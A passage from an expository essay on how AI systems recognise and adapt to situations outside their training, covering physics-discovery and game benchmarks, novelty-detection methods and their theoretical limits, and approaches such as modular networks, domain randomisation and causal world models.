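For example, suppose the altered force of gravity is proportional to 1/rᵏ, where r is distance and k is unknown. A model could measure the force at one distance and again at twice that distance. If the force falls to an eighth, k is 3, because 1/2³ = 1/8. Under ordinary gravity it would fall to a quarter. One comparison is enough if the model is right about the form of the law, but it would need more comparisons to rule out alternatives such as a law whose exponent depends on the masses.

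The benchmark has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. Each area has three altered versions of a law at each of three levels of difficulty, and each version is tested by itself, in a simple system and in a complex one. When the law is part of a system, the model must work it out from measurements that also depend on other, known equations. According to Paper Notes' *NewtonBench*, a third-party summary, GPT-5 did best, finding the correct equation in 75.9% of all tasks but only 40.3% of those with complex systems. The summary also reports that giving the stronger models a tool for running code made them do worse.

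A model that solves these tasks can do more than recite textbook laws, but it isn't solving them zero-shot, because it can observe the altered law before it answers. It also starts with a list of the variables that matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. A driver in a foreign country or someone reading a story in which physics works differently has no such list.

Whether a model has succeeded also depends on the scoring method. NewtonBench mainly checks whether the equation has the right form, regardless of the values of its constants. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a discovery method, also measures how well the proposed law predicts 5,000 new cases. These measures can give different results. A smooth curve with the wrong form might match the measurements closely over the tested range, but it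 would fail at distances the model had never tried. An equation with the right form can also predict badly because a constant is wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores predictions of experiments that the model hasn't seen, although on different tasks.

Another recent benchmark, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), leaves more for the model to find. Its normal scene is a room with three movable balls and a decorative grey tile, all obeying ordinary physics. Each of the other 14 basic scenes changes one law, so a model that assumes only one law has changed has an advantage it might not have elsewhere. The normal scene can be used to check whether a model reports an altered law even when nothing has changed.

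### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games with no instructions or even a stated goal. A player has to act, see what changes, and work out both the rules and how to win. The games require only basic knowledge, such as that objects exist and can move. People can solve all of them, although not every participant solved every game they tried.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the best AI score at the March release was 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's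 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that the model can continue to use them.

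ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what each can do with the tools built for it. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history compressed. It may therefore have failed the official test because it lost track of rules it had discovered, not because it couldn't discover them.

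Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If this vendor-reported figure holds up, Astra isn't the only model with a near-perfect score.

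Neither harness exactly matches how people play, but the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison in one respect, because human players remember their earlier moves without having to decide which to write down. With that harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even AI systems that eventually won would need far more exploration than people.

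Astra's notes help explain how it did this. In one game, it named the moving parts by colour and wrote a plan to extend part 8 to length 3, retract part 10 to length 2, then shorten part 8 to length 1. It had turned an unfamiliar picture into a few variables and rules for changing them. This is much closer to Newton's approach than to Kepler's, because a player who knows what each control does can plan sequences of moves she has never seen.

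The games are limited evidence about unfamiliar worlds. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says its benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The test also isn't zero-shot, because players learn by acting, as they do in NewtonBench.

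### What the models have already seen

The results from large models don't establish that they can handle zero-probability cases, because no outsider knows what was in their training data. Base 9 certainly has a nonzero probability in text from the web. Wu and colleagues say that it is not a novel concept, and that they chose rules that are less common than the usual ones but not unknown. For example, some programming languages number lists from 1, and the chess variant Chess 960 includes games where knights and bishops have swapped places.

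The tests also become less useful once researchers publish them. Wu and colleagues released their code, data, prompts and the models' answers. If a 2026 model scored 100% on the same questions, it might have learned to apply new rules, practised base 9 or memorised the answers. New questions would rule out memorised answers but not practice.

Altered laws of physics are harder to memorise, but a task that nobody has posed before can still have non-zero probability in training. Physicists have studied forces that fall with the cube of the distance since Newton analysed them in his *Principia*. A model trained on text about many possible force laws may only need to identify which one applies.

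It is similarly unclear whether ARC-AGI-3 tests models on situations that had zero probability in training. ARC Prize scores models on games that it doesn't publish in full, but it has also released some that anyone can play. A developer could build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. An unpublished game could then be inside the support of the training distribution, as a new language was for the networks that practised on many invented ones. Outsiders don't know how much of this practice Astra had.

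Failures are hard to interpret too, because changing a rule can make a task harder in other ways. Base 11 has an extra digit, and answers in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could name notes from well-known melodies in unusual keys. A musician might recall the melody in its usual key and then convert each note, which takes two steps instead of one.

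GPT-4 got most of the base-9 sums wrong even though the task wasn't new to it. The model had almost certainly read explanations of number bases, and it usually passed the comprehension check. Positive probability in training was therefore not enough for it to apply the rule reliably. Its performance also varied with how common a base was, so dividing tasks into those with zero and those with positive probability misses much of what makes a task hard for a language model.

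In the experiments with moving balls and simulated orbits, by contrast, the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data, but the networks were small and had not been trained on physics books. For a cleaner test of a large model, researchers could remove every mention of one rule, such as counting in bases other than ten, from its training data, as Lake and Baroni removed combinations with "jump". They could then explain the rule to the model in a few sentences and ask it to use the rule to add 27 and 62.

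## Recognising that a situation lies outside past experience

A driver who doesn't notice that her habits no longer apply will follow them as confidently as she does at home. The Singapore-trained network did the same when it kept left in Boston. Noticing matters when the usual action would be wrong, but it isn't always necessary, since people found their way through the wormhole maze without seeing anything odd.

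Many changes alter what a system observes but not what it should do. A self-driving car trained only on summer drives has no experience of Christmas lights, but it should drive past them as usual. In image recognition, a *covariate shift* changes the pictures but not their correct labels, as when a cat appears in a cartoon instead of a photograph. A *semantic shift* introduces a new category. If a program trained to label only cats and dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane, every label it can give is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that users often want a system to cope with covariate shifts rather than raise an alarm.

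A familiar-looking scene can also require a new action. An empty lane in Normandy, where people drive on the right, may look just like one in Kent, where they drive on the left, and no method can tell them apart using only the picture. The driver needs other evidence, such as a memory of crossing the Channel.

### Four ways to detect novelty

Most detection methods give each case a novelty score and flag the case if the score passes a threshold. A common measure of their quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

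The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number s for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(cat) = e^(s_cat) / (e^(s_cat) + e^(s_dog)).

If a classifier gives a picture of an aeroplane a score of 6 for cat and 1 for dog, P(cat) is 99.3%. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves no room for "neither". A picture of a cat next to a dog might get 50% for each, even if the training data contained many such pictures. Confidence therefore measures how strongly the classifier favours one label over the other, not whether either label fits.

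Li and colleagues tested this method and close variants on 14 image classifiers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images as familiar, these methods also accepted over 60% of novel ones on average. They found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The methods accepted over 92% of sentence pairs from two other collections. One collection has the same task with different sentences, so missing the change may do little harm. In the other, the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, which none of BART's three labels can express.

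Another method measures distance in the network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance from a category is

d² = Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the new case, and mᵢ and sᵢ are its average and standard deviation in that category. This works only if the network has learned features that reveal the novelty. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and the distance method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

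Even when a feature distinguishes a novel case, variation in the other features can hide it. Suppose there are 1,000 independent, normally distributed features and a novel case is unusual in only one, by three standard deviations. For familiar cases, d² averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45. The unusual feature adds 9, which is too little to notice. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for detecting one kind of novel image worked badly for others, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which kind will turn up.

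A third method, which seems closest to the definition of a zero-probability case, estimates the probability density of the training data and raises an alarm where it is low. This method can fail because a model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The model used an average of 3.464 bits per pixel value to encode new photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but only 2.389 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 such values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density. Two other types of model also gave the house numbers higher density.

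A case can have high density and still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet it would almost certainly never appear, because far more sequences have about 600 heads. Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result partly to the smaller variation in the house-number pictures, which tended to put them nearer the high-density centre of the distribution, like the all-heads sequence.

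One remedy is to flag inputs when their density is unusually high as well as when it is low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on small groups of images. The method still failed in some cases. For example, a model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs densities so close to those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

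The last method is to train several models and check whether they disagree. If one is 99% sure that a picture shows a cat and another is 99% sure it shows a dog, their average is 50% for each animal, the same as if both models had been unsure and given 50% to each. To tell these cases apart, researchers subtract the models' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average prediction. In bits, this gives 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the confident models that disagree and 1 − 1 = 0 for the unsure ones.

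But models can agree and all be wrong. Five networks trained on French roads may all learn "keep right", and they would then agree in Britain, where traffic keeps left. Li and colleagues also found that detection got worse as the training set grew. They varied only the last layer of a network, and more data can determine that layer's parameters, which left less room for disagreement. An ideal Bayesian learner would remain unsure between rules that fit French roads equally well, but an ordinary collection of networks contains only the rules that its training happened to find.

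Engineers can also train a classifier on examples of novelty. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but was less accurate on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Training a network to give less confident answers on unusual pictures improved detection of most new categories, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar ones.

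### When detection is possible at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detection method works for every pair of familiar and novel distributions. If the same observation can come from either, as with the lanes in Kent and Normandy, any detector must sometimes be wrong. The paper also proves that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two distributions never produce the same observation. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to the AUROC and again concludes that nobody should expect a universal detector.

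Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a learner also needs to know something about where novel cases can lie. Suppose it records only each car's distance from the centre line, and all French cars are between 1 and 3 metres to the right. Any finite sample of French cars has gaps, perhaps between 2.10 and 2.11 metres. If novel cases could lie in such gaps, the learner couldn't tell them from French cars it hadn't seen.

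The learner can avoid this problem if it knows that novel cases are always more than a metre from familiar ones. It can then accept everything within a metre of a training example and raise an alarm for the rest. British cars, at least a metre to the left of the line, would always trigger the alarm. False alarms would become rarer as the sample grew. The definition of a zero-probability case already requires some margin around it, but here the learner has to know a minimum size for that margin. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that sufficiently smooth densities can also make detection learnable when the supports don't overlap.

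### Why most alarms can be false

When novel cases are rare, nearly all of a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one case in 10,000 is novel, and a detector raises an alarm on 99% of novel cases and 1% of familiar ones. Among a million cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 novel ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

If half of the cases were novel, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC would be the same in both situations, because it doesn't depend on how common novel cases are. Fang and colleagues call the unknown share of novel cases one of the core difficulties of detection, since the training data contains no information about it.

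Repeated evidence helps when a change persists, as when a few cars on the left convinced the driver. Three independent alarms would raise the probability of novelty to about 99%. But alarms are often not independent. A strange building that causes a false alarm in one video frame will probably cause another in the next.

### Changing the rules mid-game

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to develop AI systems that could handle unexpected changes. When DARPA (2019) announced it, programme manager Ted Senator described four steps: recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt the response, and update the model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a set of physics puzzles with unexpected changes, reports that the programme defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world.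 A situation can be novel in this sense without having zero probability in training, because an agent can also make false assumptions about rare cases.

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe the programme's eight types of novelty, with examples from chess:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
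| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A slower opponent produces new observations but may require no change in play, whereas new winning conditions change the value of almost every move.

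Ten teams built agents and six others designed the tests, which included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. DARPA kept the two groups apart so that nobody could prepare an agent for a particular change. In each trial, an agent began with ordinary games or pictures, and the testers introduced a change at an unannounced point. A detection counted as correct only if the agent hadn't already raised a false alarm. This requirement is strict, because an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would raise at least one in 39% of trials where the change came after 50 games.

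One result was that agents could perform well without accurately detecting the change. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of one agent at Monopoly, against three standard opponents. The testers introduced a change during one of 100 games and kept it for the rest. These are some of the results:

| Change | Detection accuracy | Games won | Best competitor's wins |
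|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kind of element, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed property, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent won most of its games after the hard changes of representation, although it usually failed to detect them. Some strategies don't depend on what has changed. With hard new elements, its detection was twice as accurate as any competitor's, yet it won only slightly more than the 25% of games expected if all four players were equally good. Holder and colleagues report that describing the change, Senator's second step, didn't significantly help agents adapt. People did better than the AI agents on NovPhy, but that comparison predates current models.

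### Noticing a change without fixing the plan

Current language-model agents often notice that something is wrong and still fail. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on command-line tasks. For each task, they found an assumption behind a successful solution and made it false without telling the agent. For example, a folder where the agent would normally save its work might no longer accept new files. The goal stayed the same, and the task was still solvable.

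On one set of 140 tasks, average success fell from 84.1% on the original versions to 53.4% on the altered ones. Doing well on the originals didn't guarantee doing well on the altered versions. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the originals than Kimi-2.6 (94.5% against 92.7%), but far fewer of the altered versions (61.9% against 74.7%).

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed. Some of GPT-5.5's advantage may come from the test, because Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to create the changes, kept only tasks it could solve at least once, and used it to judge the attempts.

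When the agents were told exactly what had changed, success recovered by 71.7% of the original drop on average. Recognition alone can't explain this, since the agents often recognised the change without help. A clear description also spares an agent from diagnosing the cause and lets it plan around the problem from the start.

Training on altered tasks also helped. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, and it solved 11.1% of the altered test tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, it solved 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. But like base 9, many of these changes were probably not new to the models, since the web has plenty of advice about folders that don't accept files.

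### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be correct. If a precaution involves a loss c and would prevent a loss L in a novel situation, it is worth taking when P(novel) · L is greater than c. If the alarm is right 1% of the time, a one-minute delay is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss equivalent to more than 100 minutes.

Slowing down often has little downside. A driver who drops from 50 to 35 km/h roughly halves her braking distance and gains time to think, although a slow car on a motorway can itself be a danger. A language model can do the equivalent by reasoning for longer. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But extra reasoning takes time and computing power, and it doesn't always help. Kimi-2.6 did best at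 medium effort and slightly worse at high.

Gathering information can reveal what has changed. The models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, while the weakest took less than one extra turn. Checking carries little risk in a computer terminal, where an agent can usually inspect a folder without damaging it. It is more dangerous on a road, where a driver who enters a lane to test whether traffic keeps left may crash.

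Asking for help takes another person's time, and an agent has to know when to ask. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to seek help. *When to ASK* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that consults a language model when it is uncertain. This avoids unnecessary questions, but an agent that is confidently wrong will never ask, so the method has the same weaknesses as other detectors that rely on confidence.

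Declining to act avoids a mistake but leaves the task undone. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario for SAIL-ON in which an agent scored 1 for success, 0 for failure, and 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting the mission. To maximise its expected score, an agent that has detected the novelty should abort whenever its chance of success is below 50%. But running out of time and causing friendly casualties both scored 0, so the scoring did not reward extra caution when lives were at risk.

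*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether language-model agents know when not to act. It has no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how many of the agents' mistakes come from tasks on which people would also disagree. A self-driving car has a further problem because declining to act is itself an action, and a car that stops in the middle of an unfamiliar roundabout still has to get out of the way.

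## What a learning system would need

A driver who realises that the local rules are unfamiliar still has to decide what to do. Researchers have tried to help learning systems make such decisions by building useful assumptions into them, training them on a wider range of situations, letting them learn during the task, and giving them a model of causes that they can edit.

### Assumptions borrowed from deliberate thought

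People can chat to a passenger on the usual drive home but may ask for quiet when they reach unexpected roadworks. Goyal and Bengio use this example to argue that new situations call for a different kind of thinking. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they call fast, habitual processing *system 1* and slow, deliberate processing *system 2*. In their view, deep learning is already fairly good at system 1 tasks but lacks some of the inductive biases behind system 2.

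These biases needn't suit everything a person knows. In his 2020 lecture, Bengio suggested that people have two kinds of knowledge because some aspects of the world fit the assumptions and others don't. The knowledge that fits is mostly the kind that people can put into words. Besides localised change, Goyal and Bengio's list includes these assumptions:

- People reason about things they can name, such as agents, objects and actions, and these are often causes or effects of one another.
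- Each dependency involves only a few variables. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very little, but it predicts well where the ball will end up. It is very hard to find a rule that predicts one pixel of a picture from three others.
- Rules are reusable. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" covers one person, whereas the same rule about all humans also covers people the learner has never met.
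- Explanations and plans use short chains of causes, although the events in a chain may be far apart in time.
- Expectations and goals affect how a person interprets what she sees, especially when it is unclear, as in a dark room.
- Learning happens at different speeds. A learner can take years over stable facts, such as how things fall, if it can quickly pick up what changes, such as today's roadworks.

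If each rule involves only a few variables, a new situation may give every rule inputs that already appeared in training. For example, a scene with 20 yes-or-no features can take 1,048,576 forms, many of which may have zero probability in training. But a rule that uses three of those features has only eight possible inputs, and the learner may have seen all of them.

Li makes a similar point about *attention*, which calculates how much weight a network gives each part of its input. If attention reduces what each part of the network receives, test inputs are more likely to stay within the range that part received in training. But Li warns that choosing a few inputs at each moment may not teach a network which variables never affect each other.

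### A small shared workspace

Goyal and Bengio model system 2 on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, as Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which mostly work in parallel and without awareness. The workspace selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them, so processors that don't normally work together can cooperate on a new task.

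For example, a person can learn of a fire by smelling smoke or seeing flames. If both senses send the workspace the same message, the processor that plans an escape can use it in the same way whichever sense it came from. Goyal and Bengio think this common format makes it easier to combine pieces of knowledge in new ways. Because the workspace holds so little, solving a problem usually takes several steps, which would explain why deliberate thought is slow.

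Goyal and Bengio hypothesise that the small capacity is useful because it favours rules that involve few variables. The limit also has drawbacks. Dehaene and Naccache mention the finding that people concentrating on something else can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. A driver concentrating on keeping left could likewise miss a pedestrian.

### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that nobody knows how best to combine these assumptions in one system. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues tried several of them in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). They divided a recurrent network into small modules, each with its own parameters and memory. An ordinary recurrent network starts with all its parts connected, so to keep six processes fully separate it would have to learn to set five sixths of those connections to exactly zero.

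At each moment, their network goes through four steps:

1. Each module compares what it is looking for with the current input and with an empty input.
2. The modules that give the least weight to the empty input become active. The designer fixes how many, such as four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its memory using its own parameters. The inactive modules keep their memories unchanged.
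4. The active modules read information from the memories of all the modules, including the inactive ones.

In the first step, a module that gives the real input a score of s and the empty input a score of s₀ puts this much weight on the empty one:

e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^s).

If a module gives the real input a score of 2 and the empty input a score of 0, the weight on the empty input is 12%. If a second module gives them scores of 0 and 1, the weight is 73%, so the first module would be selected ahead of the second. Training determines which inputs each module responds to.

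In one test, the network had to repeat a short sequence of characters after waiting through a series of blank inputs. The wait lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in the test, so the longer wait had zero probability in training. In another, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 14 × 14 pixels, read one pixel at a time, and were then tested on larger pictures. The table compares the modular network with a transformer and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. An error of zero is perfect.

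| Network | Copying error after 200 blanks | Digits at 16 × 16 | Digits at 19 × 19 | Digits at 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 active | 0.00 | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | – | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Modular, all 6 active | – | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |
| LSTM | 3.56 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |

All the networks copied perfectly after 50 blanks. The modular one probably handled 200 because an inactive module's memory doesn't fade. If a network lost 1% of a stored value at each step, it would have 61% left after 50 steps but only 13% after 200.

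The digit results are less convincing. With four active modules, the network did much better than the others on larger pictures, but with five it did worse than the transformer at every size. Even the best version got most of the largest pictures wrong. So the structure helped only with a suitable number of active modules, and the best number may differ between tasks.

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight. The modular network predicted better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size from 256 to 512 units barely narrowed the gap. The balls move separately except when they collide, as the modular design assumes. The experiment therefore shows that this assumption helps when it is correct, but not that the same modules would suit a task where everything interacts.

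*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) adds learning at different speeds. In a new task, the selected modules change quickly, while the attention that selects them changes slowly.

Small differences in a network's structure can greatly affect how well it generalises. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022) reports a test in which networks had to find the object that an instruction described. A transformer scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar cases and 0.799 on new ones. A network with sparse attention scored only 0.069 on the new cases, and one that handled the attributes of objects separately scored 0.739. A network with both features scored 0.951 on familiar and new cases alike. The network needed to divide the problem into the right parts as well as use few inputs.

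*Systematicity in a Recurrent Neural Network by Factorizing Syntax and Semantics*, by Russin, Jo and colleagues, describes a network that learned how words fit together separately from what they mean. The network did substantially better than standard recurrent networks on the SCAN commands. But a designer has to know in advance how to divide the problem, and this division, which suits language, would not help with traffic rules.

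### Making the training broader

Engineers can change a system's training to include situations that would otherwise have zero probability. Practice on a map of Singapore did this for the network from Boston. In *domain randomisation*, a more general method, engineers train a system in a simulator and randomly vary anything they can't predict, such as lighting, colours or friction. They hope that the real world will look like one more variation.

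In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm without having trained on any real photographs.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) extended the method. Whenever the network did well in the simulator, a program widened the range of variation. After this training, the real hand could solve 60% of cubes that needed 15 rotations, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. It could still make most of its moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or nudged it with a toy giraffe. The simulator had included none of these, so training on broad variation also helped with some situations outside that variation.

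Broader training has limits. Designers can vary only what they think of, so a driving simulator could include a thousand kinds of weather and still have no left-hand traffic. The number of combinations also grows very fast with the number of features. Ten features with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, far too many to practise. The network therefore still has to learn about the features separately, and whether it does depends on its inductive bias.

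Variation also helps only if the network's input indicates which version of the world it is in. If the input shows only an empty lane that could be in Normandy or Kent, practice in both places won't help the network choose which side to drive on. It also needs a cue, such as a road sign, a map or the name of the country.

Large-scale pretraining, which teaches a language model to predict an enormous collection of text, depends less on what the designers can imagine. The designers don't have to think of left-hand traffic, because plenty of people have written about it. But the text can't include a rule that nobody has thought of, and GPT-4's mistakes in base 9 showed that a model can read about a rule without learning to apply it reliably.

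### Learning during the task

OpenAI's robot hand adapted during use as well as applying what it had practised. The network controlling it had a memory, and the hand got faster over its first few moves. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the hand slowed down and then recovered. The network had apparently learned during training how to work out the properties of whichever hand it was controlling.

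Language models do something similar through *in-context learning*, using instructions or examples in the prompt without changing their parameters. The agents that Singh and colleagues tested in 2026 regained over 70% of their lost success when they were told what had changed. In-context learning is also the only one of these methods that can work before the first attempt, because the prompt can describe the new rule.

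*Test-time training* goes further and temporarily changes the model's parameters. If a new task comes with ten examples, the system can repeatedly hide one, predict it from the other nine, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. It then answers the real question and discards the changes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised accuracy with ten examples from 50.5% to 57.8% on a varied set of hard language and reasoning problems.

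With *program search*, a system writes many candidate programs, runs them on the examples, and keeps or improves the ones that work. ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition describes a system from the company Poetiq that works this way, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose and revise solutions to ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. The model solved 31% of the puzzles by itself and 54% with the added search, but the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. As with training, a program that fits every example can still fail in situations the examples don't cover, just as the rule "keep right" would pass every test on French roads but fail in a country that drives on the left.

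A system that can act can create its own examples by exploring. It is hard to measure how much exploration alone contributes, but the system has to remember what it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 by improving the model's memory.

Unless someone describes the new rule in advance, all these methods need some information from the new situation, so they can't help in a strict zero-shot test. Exploration also requires a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a game.

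### A model of causes that the learner can edit

Most new video games differ from familiar ones only in their details, so a player can assume that there are objects, that some of them move, and that things happen when they touch. Tsividis and colleagues built similar assumptions into a game-playing program in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021).

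In *theory-based reinforcement learning*, the program represents a game as a set of explicit rules, such as "touching a key removes the key" or "the player wins when all the gems are gone". It works as follows:

1. It starts with many possible sets of rules and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that best explain what it has seen.
2. It looks for contacts between objects whose results it can't yet predict, and tries them out.
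3. It simulates possible moves under the likeliest rules and chooses a sequence that should win.

A game with eight types of object has 36 possible kinds of contact, including those between two objects of the same type. A program that tests contacts deliberately can therefore learn the rules quickly. Across 90 Atari-style games, one such program learned about as efficiently as people, often within minutes of play, and coped with new levels. Standard deep reinforcement learning needed far more experience.

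If keys stopped opening doors, someone could change that one rule, and the program could immediately plan with the new version. This makes the approach well suited to worlds whose laws have changed. But the program was given a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in a picture. Its designers also supplied the language for its rules, and any rule it can't express in that language has, in effect, a prior probability of zero.

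Sometimes a law changes only in the value of a number. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) proposes a way for a neural network to handle this without an explicit formula. In one example, the training data contains cannon shots with speeds from 30 to 60, but hitting a castle requires a speed of 65. The method starts from a known shot at 60 and applies a change of +5, which it has learned from pairs of slower shots. Both the starting shot and the change occur in the training data, so only their combination is new. The same idea can turn a path under one strength of gravity into a path under a stronger one.

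The combination still has to follow the pattern that the network learned. If the speeds are in metres per second, a cannon firing at 45° on flat ground without air resistance would reach 309 metres at a speed of 55, 367 at 60 and 431 at 65. The distance grows by about 59 metres and then by about 64. A network that repeated the last increase would miss by about five metres, so it has to learn that the same increase in speed adds more distance at higher speeds. That pattern would no longer hold if gravity repelled, because the shot would never land. Ousherovitch and Wang stress that their method isn't a universal solution, and that the new task must be related to known ones in ways that training has shown.

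### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

A causal model helps an agent to adapt, and may be necessary for adapting well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that makes the best decision after every one of a large set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The idea behind the proof is that an agent's decisions can reveal the probabilities they depend on. Suppose a driver takes a bridge when the chance of a jam is below one half, and a tunnel when it is above. The bridge is normally jammed with an unknown probability p. Now suppose someone deliberately blocks it on a randomly chosen share q of days. The total chance of a jam is

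q + (1 − q) · p.

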